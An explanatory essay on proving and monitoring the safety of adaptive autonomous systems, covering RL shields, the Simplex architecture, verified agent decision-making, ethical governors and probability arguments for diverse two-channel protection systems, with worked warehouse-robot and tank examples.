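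To look further ahead, the automaton has to record the valve's position and how many more steps the valve must hold it. These have six possible combinations, so with nine levels there are 54 states. The calculation works backwards from the bad outcomes. The first pass deletes the six states where the valve cannot move and the level could leave the range in the next step. In these states, the valve has one or two steps left to hold and is either open at level 8 or 9 or closed at level 1. The second pass deletes the three states from which the environment could force the tank into a deleted state. All three have two steps left to hold, with the valve open at level 6 or 7 or closed at level 2. A third pass deletes nothing, so the remaining 45 states form the winning region.

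| Valve position | Free to change | One more step to hold | Two more steps to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Levels 1 to 9 | Levels 1 to 7 | Levels 1 to 5 |
| Closed | Levels 1 to 9 | Levels 2 to 9 | Levels 3 to 9 |

Opening the valve can raise the level by 2 in the first step, and the level must then be no higher than 5 for the valve to stay open safely for the two remaining steps. Opening is therefore safe only at 3 or below. By the same reasoning, closing is safe only at 4 or above. Adding up all three steps gives the same thresholds, since three open steps can raise the level from 3 to 9 and three closed steps can lower it from 4 to 1.

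The actions the shield allows also depend on how the tank reached its present level. At level 6, a valve that is already open and free to change may stay open one more step, because it can still close at 8. A valve that is closed at level 6 must stay closed. The game for the original 100-litre tank has 602 states. Its shield blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres for the same reason, since three seconds of flow at up to 2 litres per second could add 6 litres.

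Alshiekh and colleagues describe two kinds of shield. One gives the controller a list of safe actions before it chooses, and the other replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. The replacement can be any safe action, so it may suit the task poorly. If the controller ranks actions by preference, the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

### What happens when the tank changes

The guarantee holds for every controller, so a valve controller that retrains itself each night needs no new proof. But the guarantee may no longer hold if an adaptation changes how the tank behaves. If the system switches to a stronger pump that can raise the level by 3 in a step, three open steps could add 9, and no level between 1 and 9 leaves room for that. The system cannot keep the valve closed forever either, because people would eventually empty the tank. The winning region is now empty, so no shield can enforce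 the rule with this pump, yet the old shield would still permit the valve to open at level 3.

A weaker pump causes the opposite problem. If the level can rise by only 1 in a step, opening is safe up to 6, but the old shield still blocks it at 4, 5 and 6. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as the model allows, so if the model is too cautious, the shield can still make many needless interventions.

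In the game used to construct the shield, the system wins as soon as the environment does something the model excludes, because the system only has to succeed in environments that fit the model. Taken literally, this rule means that a shield that sees the level jump by 3 moves to a state from which it permits every action. Designers of a self-adaptive system would want the reverse, since the jump proves that the model no longer fits. They could use it to trigger a fallback and a recalculation.

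Recalculation is realistic for a tank with 54 states, but larger systems require compromises. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) study systems that mix continuous motion with sudden changes of mode. Computing an exact shield for these systems is intractable, so they sample the system's behaviour and build an approximate shield, which gives statistical evidence of safety instead of a proof.

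*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates more of the work. It generates the model from a simulated grid world, computes the risk of each action in each state, and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. A threshold above zero allows some risk by design, and the shielded learners still had a few violations. Because the simulator is itself the environment, the method also avoids the problem of checking whether the model still matches the environment, which adaptation would otherwise create.

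A shield can also learn from operation. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) starts with a small safe region and enlarges it as data arrive. It uses one batch of runs to propose a larger region and a separate batch to certify it, because a region tends to look safe on the data it was fitted to. This suits a system whose behaviour is unknown but fixed. If the system adapts after the second batch, the certificate applies only to its earlier behaviour.

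### The Simplex architecture

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so engineers usually work with regions instead of lists of states. The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and their colleagues developed. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its early purposes included testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while the system ran, which is one form of adaptation.

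The architecture has an untrusted controller that performs well and does not need to be verified, a simpler trusted controller as a fallback, and a monitor that switches between them. The proof concerns the recoverable region, the set of states from which the trusted controller can bring the system back without breaking the safety limits.

Engineers often find such a region with a Lyapunov function, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls continuously while the trusted controller is running, so a system that starts below a given energy level stays below it.

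Suppose the warehouse robot must stay within 1 metre of the centre line of its aisle. Let *x* be its distance from the line in metres, and *y* the speed at which it drifts away, in metres per second. The trusted controller changes *y* at a rate of −*x* − *y*, so it pushes harder the further out and the faster the robot is. A suitable Lyapunov function is

*V* = 1.5*x*² + *xy* + *y*²,

which falls at a rate of *x*² + *y*² under this controller. The largest region of this shape that stays within 1 metre of the line is *V* ≤ 1.25. A robot 0.6 metres out and drifting at 0.5 metres per second has *V* = 1.09, so it is inside the region and the trusted controller can recover it.

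The monitor must hand over control before a period in which the system could leave the region. If a period lasts 0.1 seconds and the untrusted controller can accelerate the drift by at most 1 metre per second squared, the robot could be 0.655 metres out and drifting at 0.6 metres per second by the end of the period. That gives *V* = 1.40, so the monitor must switch now, although the current state is still recoverable.

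The proof covers one period at a time and assumes the robot starts inside the region. If the untrusted controller cannot take the robot out of the region during the period, the robot is still inside at the end. If the untrusted controller could take it out, the trusted controller takes over while the robot is still inside and keeps it there. Either way, the robot starts the next period inside the region, so the same argument applies to every later period.

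Waiting to switch until the robot nears the 1-metre limit can be too late. At 0.95 metres and drifting at 0.5 metres per second, the robot is still within the limit, but it can reach 1.04 metres even after an immediate switch. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing safe states with recoverable ones a common error.

### What the Simplex proof assumes

The monitor needs a correct model of how the system responds to the trusted controller, and a bound on what the untrusted controller can do in one period. It also needs the true state, or an estimate with a known maximum error so that it can shrink the region by that amount. The check and the switch must finish on time. The trusted controller must have enough control to undo what the untrusted one has done, and Al-Eryani requires it to have strictly more control than that.

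A robot 0.5 metres out and drifting at 0.2 metres per second is well inside the region. But if sensing, calculation and switching add 0.3 seconds to the 0.1-second period, the untrusted controller could bring *V* to 1.41 before the fallback acts, so the monitor has to switch in this state too. Nesti and colleagues warn that engineers must measure the whole delay, and that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

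Replacing or retraining the untrusted controller leaves the proof intact if the new one respects the same bounds, but a change to the machine can invalidate it. Suppose the adaptation loop lets the robot carry loads that triple its mass, without increasing its motor force. If the robot starts on the centre line, drifting at 1.1 metres per second (*V* = 1.21), it peaks at 0.60 metres from the line when unloaded and 1.30 metres when loaded. A monitor that still uses the old region would classify this starting state as recoverable even with the load.

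The region can also be much too small. At 0.6 metres and a drift of 0.8 metres per second, *V* is 1.66, yet the trusted controller would hold the unloaded robot to a peak of 0.86 metres. The formula describes an ellipse, but the true recoverable region has a different shape, so the monitor intervenes needlessly in recoverable states outside the ellipse. For some machines, nobody can write down adequate equations. On a small rover, Nesti and colleagues used limits on quantities such as speed and distance to obstacles, which is practical but does not prove that the fallback can recover from every state within those limits.

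Other designs do not rely on a fixed region. A safety filter adjusts each action just enough to keep it acceptable, and a reachability checker predicts all the states the system could enter from its current state. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* that filters can make the controls switch rapidly back and forth near the boundary, and that both methods may need more computation than a small onboard computer can finish in time.

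### Recoverable regions built at runtime

Jäger and colleagues do the heavy computation before release and combine the results during operation. Their robot delivers parcels on pavements and must stay within 1 metre of its path. A fallback's ability to recover depends on how sharply the path bends, so they divide the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each fallback and each range, they compute the starting states from which the fallback returns the robot to a small stable region around the path without crossing the 1-metre limit.

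At runtime, the monitor finds the ranges of curvature that the robot may meet during a recovery, and it accepts a state only if the robot can recover from that state in every range. A straight stretch ahead involves few ranges, so the accepted region is larger than it would be if the monitor had to allow for every bend in the city. The monitor also has several fallbacks, which are versions of one path-following controller with different speeds and other settings. The untrusted controller may continue if at least one fallback is suitable. During a recovery, the monitor may switch to a faster fallback but never to a slower one, which limits the number of switches.

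Jäger and colleagues claim that this guarantee also holds when the curvature changes during the recovery. This claim seems to need more argument, because the calculation for each range does not rule out a failure when the bend changes direction. A state may be recoverable on a steady left-hand bend and also on a steady right-hand bend, but the first half of a left-hand recovery could take the robot to a position from which it cannot recover on a right-hand bend.

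The method handles the adaptations and conditions that engineers anticipated, much like Diemert and Weber's presets that are safe only under stated conditions. Jäger and colleagues acknowledge that it is limited to the parameters defined at design time. The monitor could select a region for the heavier robot only if payload was one of those parameters; otherwise, someone has to redo the calculation. The monitor also relies on a map of what lies ahead, so an error in the map can make it choose the wrong ranges.

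### When the measurements are corrupt

All these switching rules depend on knowing the state. Al-Eryani asks when a monitor can still apply its rule if an attacker controls some of its measurements. The setting is a mobile phone network, where a learned controller balances load between cells and many of the measurements come from handsets that an attacker could own.

Suppose an attacker can falsify any *q* measurement channels. A monitor that interrupts the untrusted controller only when the system has actually left its permitted zone can guarantee safety if and only if the system's state can still be determined after any 2*q* channels are removed. The theorem assumes noise-free measurements, an instant switch, and an untrusted controller that can steer the system into the states the attack conceals.

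The warehouse robot's voltage sensors show where the factor of two comes from. With three sensors, at most one of them wrong, the other two agree, so the majority reading is correct. With only two sensors, if one reads full and the other reads empty, no algorithm can tell which is wrong, because a full battery and an empty one could both produce those readings.

The monitor does not always need the full state, because it only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on. Al-Eryani proves a weaker condition for this than for recovering the full state. Trusted channels help even more, because if the sensors an attacker cannot reach are enough on their own to determine the side, all the other sensors can give false readings.

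Where the condition fails, the monitor can still avoid missing hazards by switching to the fallback whenever at least one state consistent with the readings would be dangerous. This causes needless interventions and lets an attacker who can drive the system towards the boundary trigger the fallback at will. With noisy measurements, even this protection holds only with a certain probability.

Al-Eryani excludes an attacker who can alter the system itself or the way its sensors respond to it. An adaptation can change both without any attacker, for example by moving load between different cells or replacing a sensor. The engineers must then test the condition again on a model of the changed system. If that model comes from data, the test is sensitive to small errors. In Al-Eryani's calculations, the number of false channels the monitor could apparently tolerate changed by a factor of three when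 the model was off by a fraction of a per cent, so he recommends reporting the safety margin along with the number.

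## Proofs about decisions, and why they do not cover outcomes

Shields and Simplex monitors guard an unverified decision-maker. Another approach is to make the decision-maker small enough for a computer to check, then verify it directly. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes how to prove that a system never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe. The proof covers only how the system chooses actions, so a system with false beliefs can still cause harm.

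### A small agent for the large choices

Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide an autonomous system into three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware, which engineers test in real surroundings. The middle layer is control software for continuous tasks such as steering, and engineers analyse this software mathematically and test it in simulation. The top layer is a "rational agent", a program that makes the occasional large choices, such as picking a new destination or responding to a fault. In the warehouse robot, the control software would follow the aisle and the agent would decide which aisle to take.

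Programmers write the agent in a language built around beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is a stored entry, such as "the main aisle is blocked", and it can be false. A goal is something the agent should achieve, and an intention is a goal for which it has selected a plan. For example, a rule might make the agent take the outer aisle if its goal is to deliver a bin and it believes the main aisle is blocked. Because these reasons are explicit in the program, engineers can check both what the agent chooses and why.

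The agent rarely uses exact sensor values. Other software reduces them to simpler facts, such as whether the battery has fallen below a threshold, which keeps the number of possible situations manageable. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fisher says he wants to keep the agent as small as possible because verifying a very large one is probably infeasible.

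The model checker runs the agent's actual program. Whenever the program reads information from outside, the checker tries every possible combination of inputs and follows the execution that results from each. Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper with the same title, gives an example with two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. There are only four combinations. If the programmer has given the path rule priority, the checker finds that the robot drives on when it detects both a path and an obstacle.

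Dennis says that the method typically finds errors like this one, where several things happen at once. Fisher, Dennis and Webster found another in a satellite controller. If the satellite received a message to move to a new position while recovering from a broken fuel line, it could try to go to two places at once. They discovered the bug because an attempted proof failed.

### A verified cruise control

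*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to a car's cruise control. The agent's goal is to drive at the speed limit. It accelerates if it believes that this is safe and that the driver is not using the pedals, and brakes when it no longer believes it is safe. Its four possible inputs are "safe", "at the speed limit", "driver accelerates" and "driver brakes". The "safe" input comes from a formula for the distance between cars, which other researchers had already proved prevents collisions in their model of the traffic.

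Dennis and colleagues proved that whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front. They did not repeat the safety analysis behind the formula for that distance, and they state that their result assumes the agent's car calculates the safe distance correctly.

In the later paper, Dennis reports checking a second property, that once the car has believed it is safe, it must eventually either believe it is safe again or believe it is braking. The checker first allowed any of the 16 combinations of four inputs to follow any other, and it confirmed the property after examining 4,906 states in 32 minutes and 17 seconds.

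The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. If these limits apply to the inputs at each moment, they leave ten of the 16 input combinations. The second check needed 1,677 states and took 8 minutes 22 seconds, about a quarter of the time of the first. The faster proof does not cover a driver who breaks either assumption.

### From a correct choice to a safe outcome

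An ordinary safety property has the form □¬bad, where □ means "at every moment" and ¬ means "not". Dennis and colleagues replace it with □**B**¬bad, which means at every moment the agent believes nothing bad is happening. Engineers can check this formula without a detailed model of the outside world, because it concerns only the contents of the agent's program.

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is a weaker requirement. If the warehouse robot's camera fails, the robot may have no belief about whether someone is in the aisle. It would then satisfy the paraphrase and could keep driving, but it would violate the formula, which requires it to believe that nothing bad is happening.

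For choices, Fisher, Dennis and Webster use the rule

**B**(φ → ◊bad) → ¬**I**φ,

where ◊ means "eventually" and **I** means "the agent intends". If the agent believes that achieving φ will eventually lead to something bad, it does not intend φ. A model checker can prove that an agent always obeys this rule. To prove that the robot's choices never cause a collision, engineers need three more premises:

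- The agent's beliefs about its situation are true and include everything relevant.
- Each action has the effects that the agent's model predicts.
- The specification lists every hazard through which a choice could cause a collision.

From these premises, the argument is by contradiction. Suppose one of the robot's choices causes a collision. The list of hazards is complete, so the collision must come from a hazard on it. The model predicts that hazard from the true situation, which the agent has in its beliefs. So the agent believed the action would lead to something bad, and by the proven rule it did not choose that action.

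Any one of the premises can fail while the other two hold. A person standing behind a rack makes a belief false, and a wet floor makes the brakes less effective than the model predicts. The specification might list people and forklifts but omit a ladder with someone on it.

The third premise is particularly hard to establish. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Vassev, a software engineer who has worked on space systems, discusses a driverless car that should never injure a pedestrian. He proposes that engineers list the critical situations and write a rule for each, such as slowing to 20 miles per hour near a school, or turning off the engine if the brakes malfunction near pedestrians. A proof could show that the car always follows the second rule, but the car could still injure a pedestrian, because it keeps rolling with its engine off and in many cars the driver also loses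 power steering. Vassev warns that engineers can also make errors when they write down the safety requirements, so formal methods do not remove the need for testing.

Writing requirements as formulas can at least expose some bad ones. Fisher, Dennis and Webster translated parts of the British Rules of the Air for an unmanned aircraft. One rule requires a right turn when another aircraft approaches head-on. Another requires left turns near an aerodrome unless the aircraft has other instructions. The two formulas conflict if the aircraft meets another head-on while making a navigation turn near an aerodrome.

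The rule against choosing unsafe actions also assumes that a safe action exists. If the robot believes that braking, swerving and continuing are all dangerous, the rule forbids all three, even though the robot must do something. Fisher, Dennis and Webster planned a probabilistic version, in which the agent never chooses an action that it believes is more likely to end badly than the alternatives.

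### Wrong beliefs and lucky escapes

Suppose engineers have proved that the warehouse robot never enters an aisle it has classified as occupied. The robot reaches an occupied aisle 100 times a day, and its perception software misses the person in 1 of every 10,000 encounters. On average, the robot will decide whether to enter based on a missed detection once every 100 days (100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 times per day). The chance of this happening at least once in the first 100 days is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In a fleet of 50 such robots, it would happen once every two days on average.

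The proof does not change these figures, because it covers only what the agent does with its beliefs. Most of the errors may be harmless, since the person can step aside or a bumper sensor can stop the robot. If one error in 20 leads to a collision, a single robot would have a collision about every five and a half years, but the fleet would have one every 40 days. Real accidents have also happened when software responded as designed to a false sensor reading.

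Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept that a verified decision can still lead to a bad outcome. In one of their examples, a robot searches a disaster area for survivors. They verified that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it also believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. It might still leave behind a person under the rubble whom its sensors could not detect. The search would then have failed, but in their view the robot would not be incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

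A faulty process can also have a good outcome. Suppose a second warehouse robot has perfect perception but contains Dennis's priority error, so it drives on whenever it detects both a clear path and a person. This combination occurs in 1 encounter out of 1,000, and nine times out of ten the person moves away. At 100 encounters a day, the robot wrongly drives on ten times every 100 days on average. It hits someone once, and avoids a collision the other nine times only because the person moves.

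If every perception miss by the first robot ended in a collision, the two robots would have the same accident rate. An investigator could tell them apart from a log of each agent's beliefs, but not from collision records alone. The first robot needs better perception and the second needs a corrected rule. A model checker would find the second robot's error before anyone was hurt, whereas a short trial with no accidents could easily miss it.

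### Monitoring the assumptions

Dennis proposes checking the proof's assumptions while the system runs. Engineers write the assumptions about the environment once, in a notation that limits which events can occur and in what order. Software uses this description to generate both the model checker's environment and a runtime monitor. During operation, the monitor reports any event that the description rules out.

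The researchers tested this on the cruise control. The original program could override a driver who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. They removed this protection, so the program was correct only on the assumption that drivers never accelerate when it is unsafe. They then ran it in a motorway simulation where the driver could accelerate at any time. The monitor detected the broken assumption and gave a warning.

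By the time of the warning, the driver had already accelerated and the proof no longer applied. Dennis suggests that the system might then record the event, hand control to a person or enter a fail-safe mode, but does not say which it should do. Only the last two could prevent harm, and only if the person or the fail-safe mode acted in time.

The monitor would detect two pedals pressed together, because that conflicts with the assumptions. But if the perception system reports an empty aisle when someone is standing in it, the report may be consistent with every listed assumption, so the monitor would allow all the decisions based on wrong information in the warehouse example. Like the nuclear robot's safety wrapper, it would need its own sensor to catch them.

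Engineers can also narrow the gap by verifying other parts of the system and combining the proofs. Dennis describes a platoon of vehicles driving close together behind a human driver. One proof showed that a vehicle never starts to join without believing that the leader has agreed. Another, made with a tool that handles timing, showed that if the leader has agreed, the vehicle behind the gap has already made room. Together, the proofs show that no vehicle starts to join before there is space. The combined result covers what the vehicles do as well as what the agents believe, but it still depends on models of the vehicles and their communications.

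Combining proofs can leave gaps between them. For a search-and-rescue rover, each component had a contract stating its assumptions and guarantees. Under its contract, the component that selects destinations had to pick the hottest location whenever the rover did not need to recharge. The contract covered any set of locations, but Dennis acknowledges that the model checker had verified this guarantee only for specific sets.

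### Agents that change their own plans

All of these proofs concern agents whose rules stay fixed, but a self-adaptive system may change the rules that engineers have verified. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had not examined learning in any detail. Diana Spears, who earlier published as Diana Gordon, was already presenting work on verifying agents that adapt around 2000. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2011) asks which changes to a verified plan are certain to preserve its properties, so that the agent can make them without verifying the plan again.

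The plan is a diagram of states whose transitions depend on the agents' actions. In the main example, two rovers and a lander explore a planet. One rover collects samples and passes them to the other, which takes them to the lander. Gordon considers two kinds of property. An invariance property forbids something at all times, such as a rover delivering to the lander while the lander is transmitting to Earth. A response property requires one event to follow another. For example, after the first rover delivers its samples, the lander must eventually receive something.

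A plan satisfies a property if every sequence of actions it allows satisfies that property. Removing a transition, or narrowing the condition for taking it, can only remove sequences. The remaining sequences already satisfied every property that held before, so those properties still hold. Adding a transition or widening a condition can introduce new sequences that the old proof does not cover.

Moving a condition from one transition to another can preserve some properties and violate others. Suppose a response property requires a robot to eventually deliver something after every request, and a request normally moves the robot from "waiting" to "delivering". A learned change then keeps it in "waiting" when a request arrives. The robot takes no action that it could not take before, so any ban on particular actions still holds. But it could now receive requests forever without delivering anything,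 which violates the response property.

| Change to the plan | Invariance properties | Response properties |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition or narrow its condition | Preserved | Preserved |
| Move a condition to an existing transition from the same state, or make the agent stay in that state | Preserved | Need a new check |
| Move a condition to a new transition to another state | Need a new check | Need a new check |
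| Add a transition or widen its condition | Need a new check | Need a new check |

These results apply when learning changes a single plan, which may be a joint plan for several agents. If each agent has its own plan, engineers must work out how a change to one plan affects the combination. For example, a lander that transmits for longer does nothing new by itself, but it might now be transmitting when a rover arrives to deliver.

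The guarantee for removals also fails to ensure that the plan is still usable. A plan that allows no sequences satisfies every property, because it has no sequence that could violate one. Gordon therefore requires the learner to check for usability, but leaves an efficient method for later work.

When a change needs a new check, the agent can often limit the check to the changed part and whatever depends on it. In an interview with MIRI, Spears gives the example of a robot that must stay a minimum distance from another robot. If learning changes one destination in a large plan from location 4 to location 6, the agent does not have to verify the whole plan again.

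Gordon reports that one of these methods was, at best, half a billion times faster than standard verification, but Spears told MIRI that the plan being checked was tiny compared with those real agents would use. The computation needed to check a joint plan also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has ten states, three agents have up to 1,000 joint states and six have up to a million.

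The whole process checks proposed adaptations, permitting a learned change if the properties still hold and otherwise giving a counterexample that can guide the choice of another. The proofs cover sequences of actions but not their physical effects, so the three extra premises are still needed. In the interview, Spears said she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex real problems and had come to favour runtime checking.

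### Robots that simulate the consequences

In his interview with MIRI, Fisher describes a trend towards giving robots a "governor" that assesses whether a proposed action is safe or ethical before the robot takes it. He suggests that engineers could treat the governor as another agent making high-level choices about which actions to permit.

Winfield, Blum and Liu built a governor called a consequence engine, described in *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014). For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby, and estimates the resulting harm. It normally rules out actions that endanger the robot. But if a person is in danger, it selects the action that leaves that person in the least danger, even if this puts the robot at risk.

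In the trials, other small robots stood in for people heading for a hole. The rescuer diverted a single "person" by moving into its path, but when there were two, it often hesitated between them and in some trials saved neither. The engine chose again every moment without favoring a rescue already under way, so a small change in position could send the rescuer back the other way.

The warehouse robot that kept switching aisles had a similar fault. Each choice can follow the rule while the sequence of choices fails, and a proof about single choices would not reveal this. Engineers could add a requirement that the robot finish any rescue it starts, and verify that the robot meets it. Whom the robot should save first is a question of validation, which a model checker cannot answer.

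Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, used agent verification to check that a consequence engine selects the best option according to its ethical rules. The proof takes the simulated outcomes as given. If the simulation models people as walking in straight lines and someone turns, the engine may select the best option for the predicted outcome but not for the actual one.

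*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) argues that software able to predict and prevent harm can also be used to cause it. The paper shows that small changes to the rules for selecting actions could turn a helpful robot into a competitive or aggressive one. The risk is greater with a capable checking layer than with a simple one, because someone who tampers with a capable layer can use it to predict which action would hurt a person most, while tampering with a speed limiter can only remove its protection.

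One response is to make the layer harder to alter. In her MIRI interview, Spears recommends that monitors and safety shutoffs be separate from the system's main control and have no connection to the internet. This would protect against remote attackers but not against an owner or manufacturer with access to the code. Repeating the verification after every update would catch an accidental change to the rules but would not stop someone who can also change the specification. Protection against deliberate misuse therefore also depends on who has access to the system and who inspects it.

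### Trust and blame

Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider it most important to show that an agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes is unsafe. They compare this with how we judge people. We regard someone as behaving safely if they consider all the information they have and competently choose the safest option. By this standard, an agent is "innocent" if it causes harm because its beliefs are inaccurate, but not if it chose an action it believed was dangerous.

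They also see a use for such proofs in certification. Safety arguments for aircraft usually include the assumption that a pilot with suitable information and abilities will try to keep the aircraft safe. The evidence for this assumption can be better for an agent than for a pilot, because engineers can examine every choice an agent might make, while nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions in detail.

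The comparison with people also shows why good intentions are not enough. People have a duty to take care that their beliefs are accurate. Pilots must pass medical examinations, and we blame a driver who hits someone after failing to clear ice from the windscreen, even if the driver believed the road was empty. For a robot, that duty falls on the people who chose its sensors, wrote its specification and decided where it could operate, even if the robot is not to blame. Fisher, Dennis and Webster require a separate analysis of how accurate and reliable the system's beliefs are, so they do not claim that verified decisions are sufficient for safety.

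David Atkinson, who researches trust between people and autonomous systems, says in MIRI's *David J. Atkinson on autonomous systems* that testing and formal methods help to avoid errors in design and implementation, but that this is different from ensuring desirable behaviour. They make a system more reliable "as designed", but the design may be wrong, and reliability is only one part of trust. According to Atkinson, people also want evidence that a machine is capable, predictable, transparent and safe.

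Atkinson's research aims to identify what would make an autonomous system deserve human trust. One draft requirement is that the system recognise when its behaviour could harm someone's interests. Such a system depends on accurate beliefs as much as the verified agents do, because a robot that has not detected a person cannot recognise that it is about to hit them.

He also thinks people trust machines too much in many applications. A proof could make this worse if users take "formally verified" to mean that the robot cannot hit anyone. A supervisor who knows that the proof covers only the robot's decisions has a reason to keep the robot's sensors clean and keep people out of aisles where it sees poorly.

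## Probability arguments for a second layer

Suppose the warehouse robot's controller wrongly drives towards a person in 1 out of every 1,000 encounters, and a separate checking layer fails to stop the robot in 1 out of every 1,000. Multiplying the two rates, which gives one collision in a million encounters, is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that the checker is no more likely to fail when the controller fails than at any other time. If both fail mainly when someone is crouching behind a rack, the collision rate could be close to 1 in 1,000.

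### An experiment on independence

N-version programming relies on the same multiplication. Several people each write a program from one specification, all the programs run on the same input, and the majority decides the output. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of whether such programs fail independently.

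Working separately, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted extra version. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

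Some pairs were much worse than the average. One version failed 323 times, and a version from the other university failed on all of those inputs. The second version's overall failure rate was below 1 in 1,000, so multiplying the two versions' failure rates would have underestimated their joint failures by a factor of about a thousand.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. Knight and Leveson attribute this error to a lack of understanding of geometry. They rule out the specification as the cause, partly because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They leave open the hypothesis that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different programmers to the same mistakes.

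The experiment covered a single problem, with programs no longer than about 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may add less reliability than the multiplication predicts. Supporters of the method objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of misdescribing the work. Interest in the method has since revived because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, though versions from the same model may well share mistakes too.

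Multiplying two channels' failure probabilities assumes that the channels fail independently, which engineers cannot easily confirm by measuring how often they fail together. To be 95% confident that the joint failure rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million demands (occasions on which the protection has to act) without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

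### A checker that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case where multiplying probabilities is valid without assuming that the two channels fail independently. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. Its target was to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The second system is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

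Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *p*A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let *p*B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system is safe whenever A succeeds, and also whenever B is perfect. It can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails every time A does. This gives

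P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *p*A × *p*B.

The last step is valid because imperfection is a property of B as a whole and does not vary from one demand to the next. If engineers already know *p*A, learning that B has a flaw does not change their estimate of the probability that A will fail on a given demand.

With *p*A = 1 in 1,000 and *p*B = 1 in 100, the bound is 1 in 100,000. Suppose 100 projects each build a version of B, and one version is flawed. If each version faces 1,000 demands alongside A, there are 100,000 demands. A fails on about 100 of them, and about one of those failures occurs when A is paired with the flawed version.

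But a real power station has only one B. There is a 99% chance that A and B will never fail together and a 1% chance that they will fail together on up to 1 in 1,000 demands. The bound of 1 in 100,000 is an average over these two possibilities. This matters for a fleet of robots with identical checkers, because a design flaw in one checker would be present in all of them.

"Possibly perfect" is therefore a different claim from "very reliable". If B were known to fail on 1 in 100 demands, those demands could include all of the ones on which A fails, or none of them, so the joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000. To combine the failure rates of two channels that are merely reliable, assessors also need to know to what extent the same demands are difficult for both.

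Claims of reliability and claims of perfection also need different evidence. Assessors can support a claim of reliability with a large number of representative tests, and an occasional failure only lowers the estimate. Support for a claim of perfection comes from simplicity, proofs and analysis, and a single failure during the final assessment refutes it. If engineers already know that a checker misses some hazards, *p*B is 1 and the bound is no better than A's failure rate.

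### Doubts that rise together

Assessors do not know *p*A and *p*B exactly, and their uncertainties about the two may be linked. For example, if A fails in testing, they may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would also make them less confident in B.

Suppose the requirements are equally likely to be good or poor. If they are good, *p*A is 0.0002 and *p*B is 0.002. If they are poor, the values are 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, whose product is 0.00001. But the average of the two products is 0.0000164, which is 64% higher.

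Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a probability *C* that both channels share a fault, such as a wrong requirement. They assume that the system always fails if such a fault exists, so the bound becomes

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*A × *p*B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for *C*, which raises the example's total to about 1 in 50,000. Improving the channels further brings little benefit. If *p*A and *p*B were each 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because of *C*.

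Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, offer a method that does not need *C*. Assessors multiply the two claims and add the doubts. If they are 95% confident that *p*A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90% confident that *p*B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands. The method sets no limit on the probability of failure for the remaining 15%. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, require only "quasi-perfection" instead of perfection.

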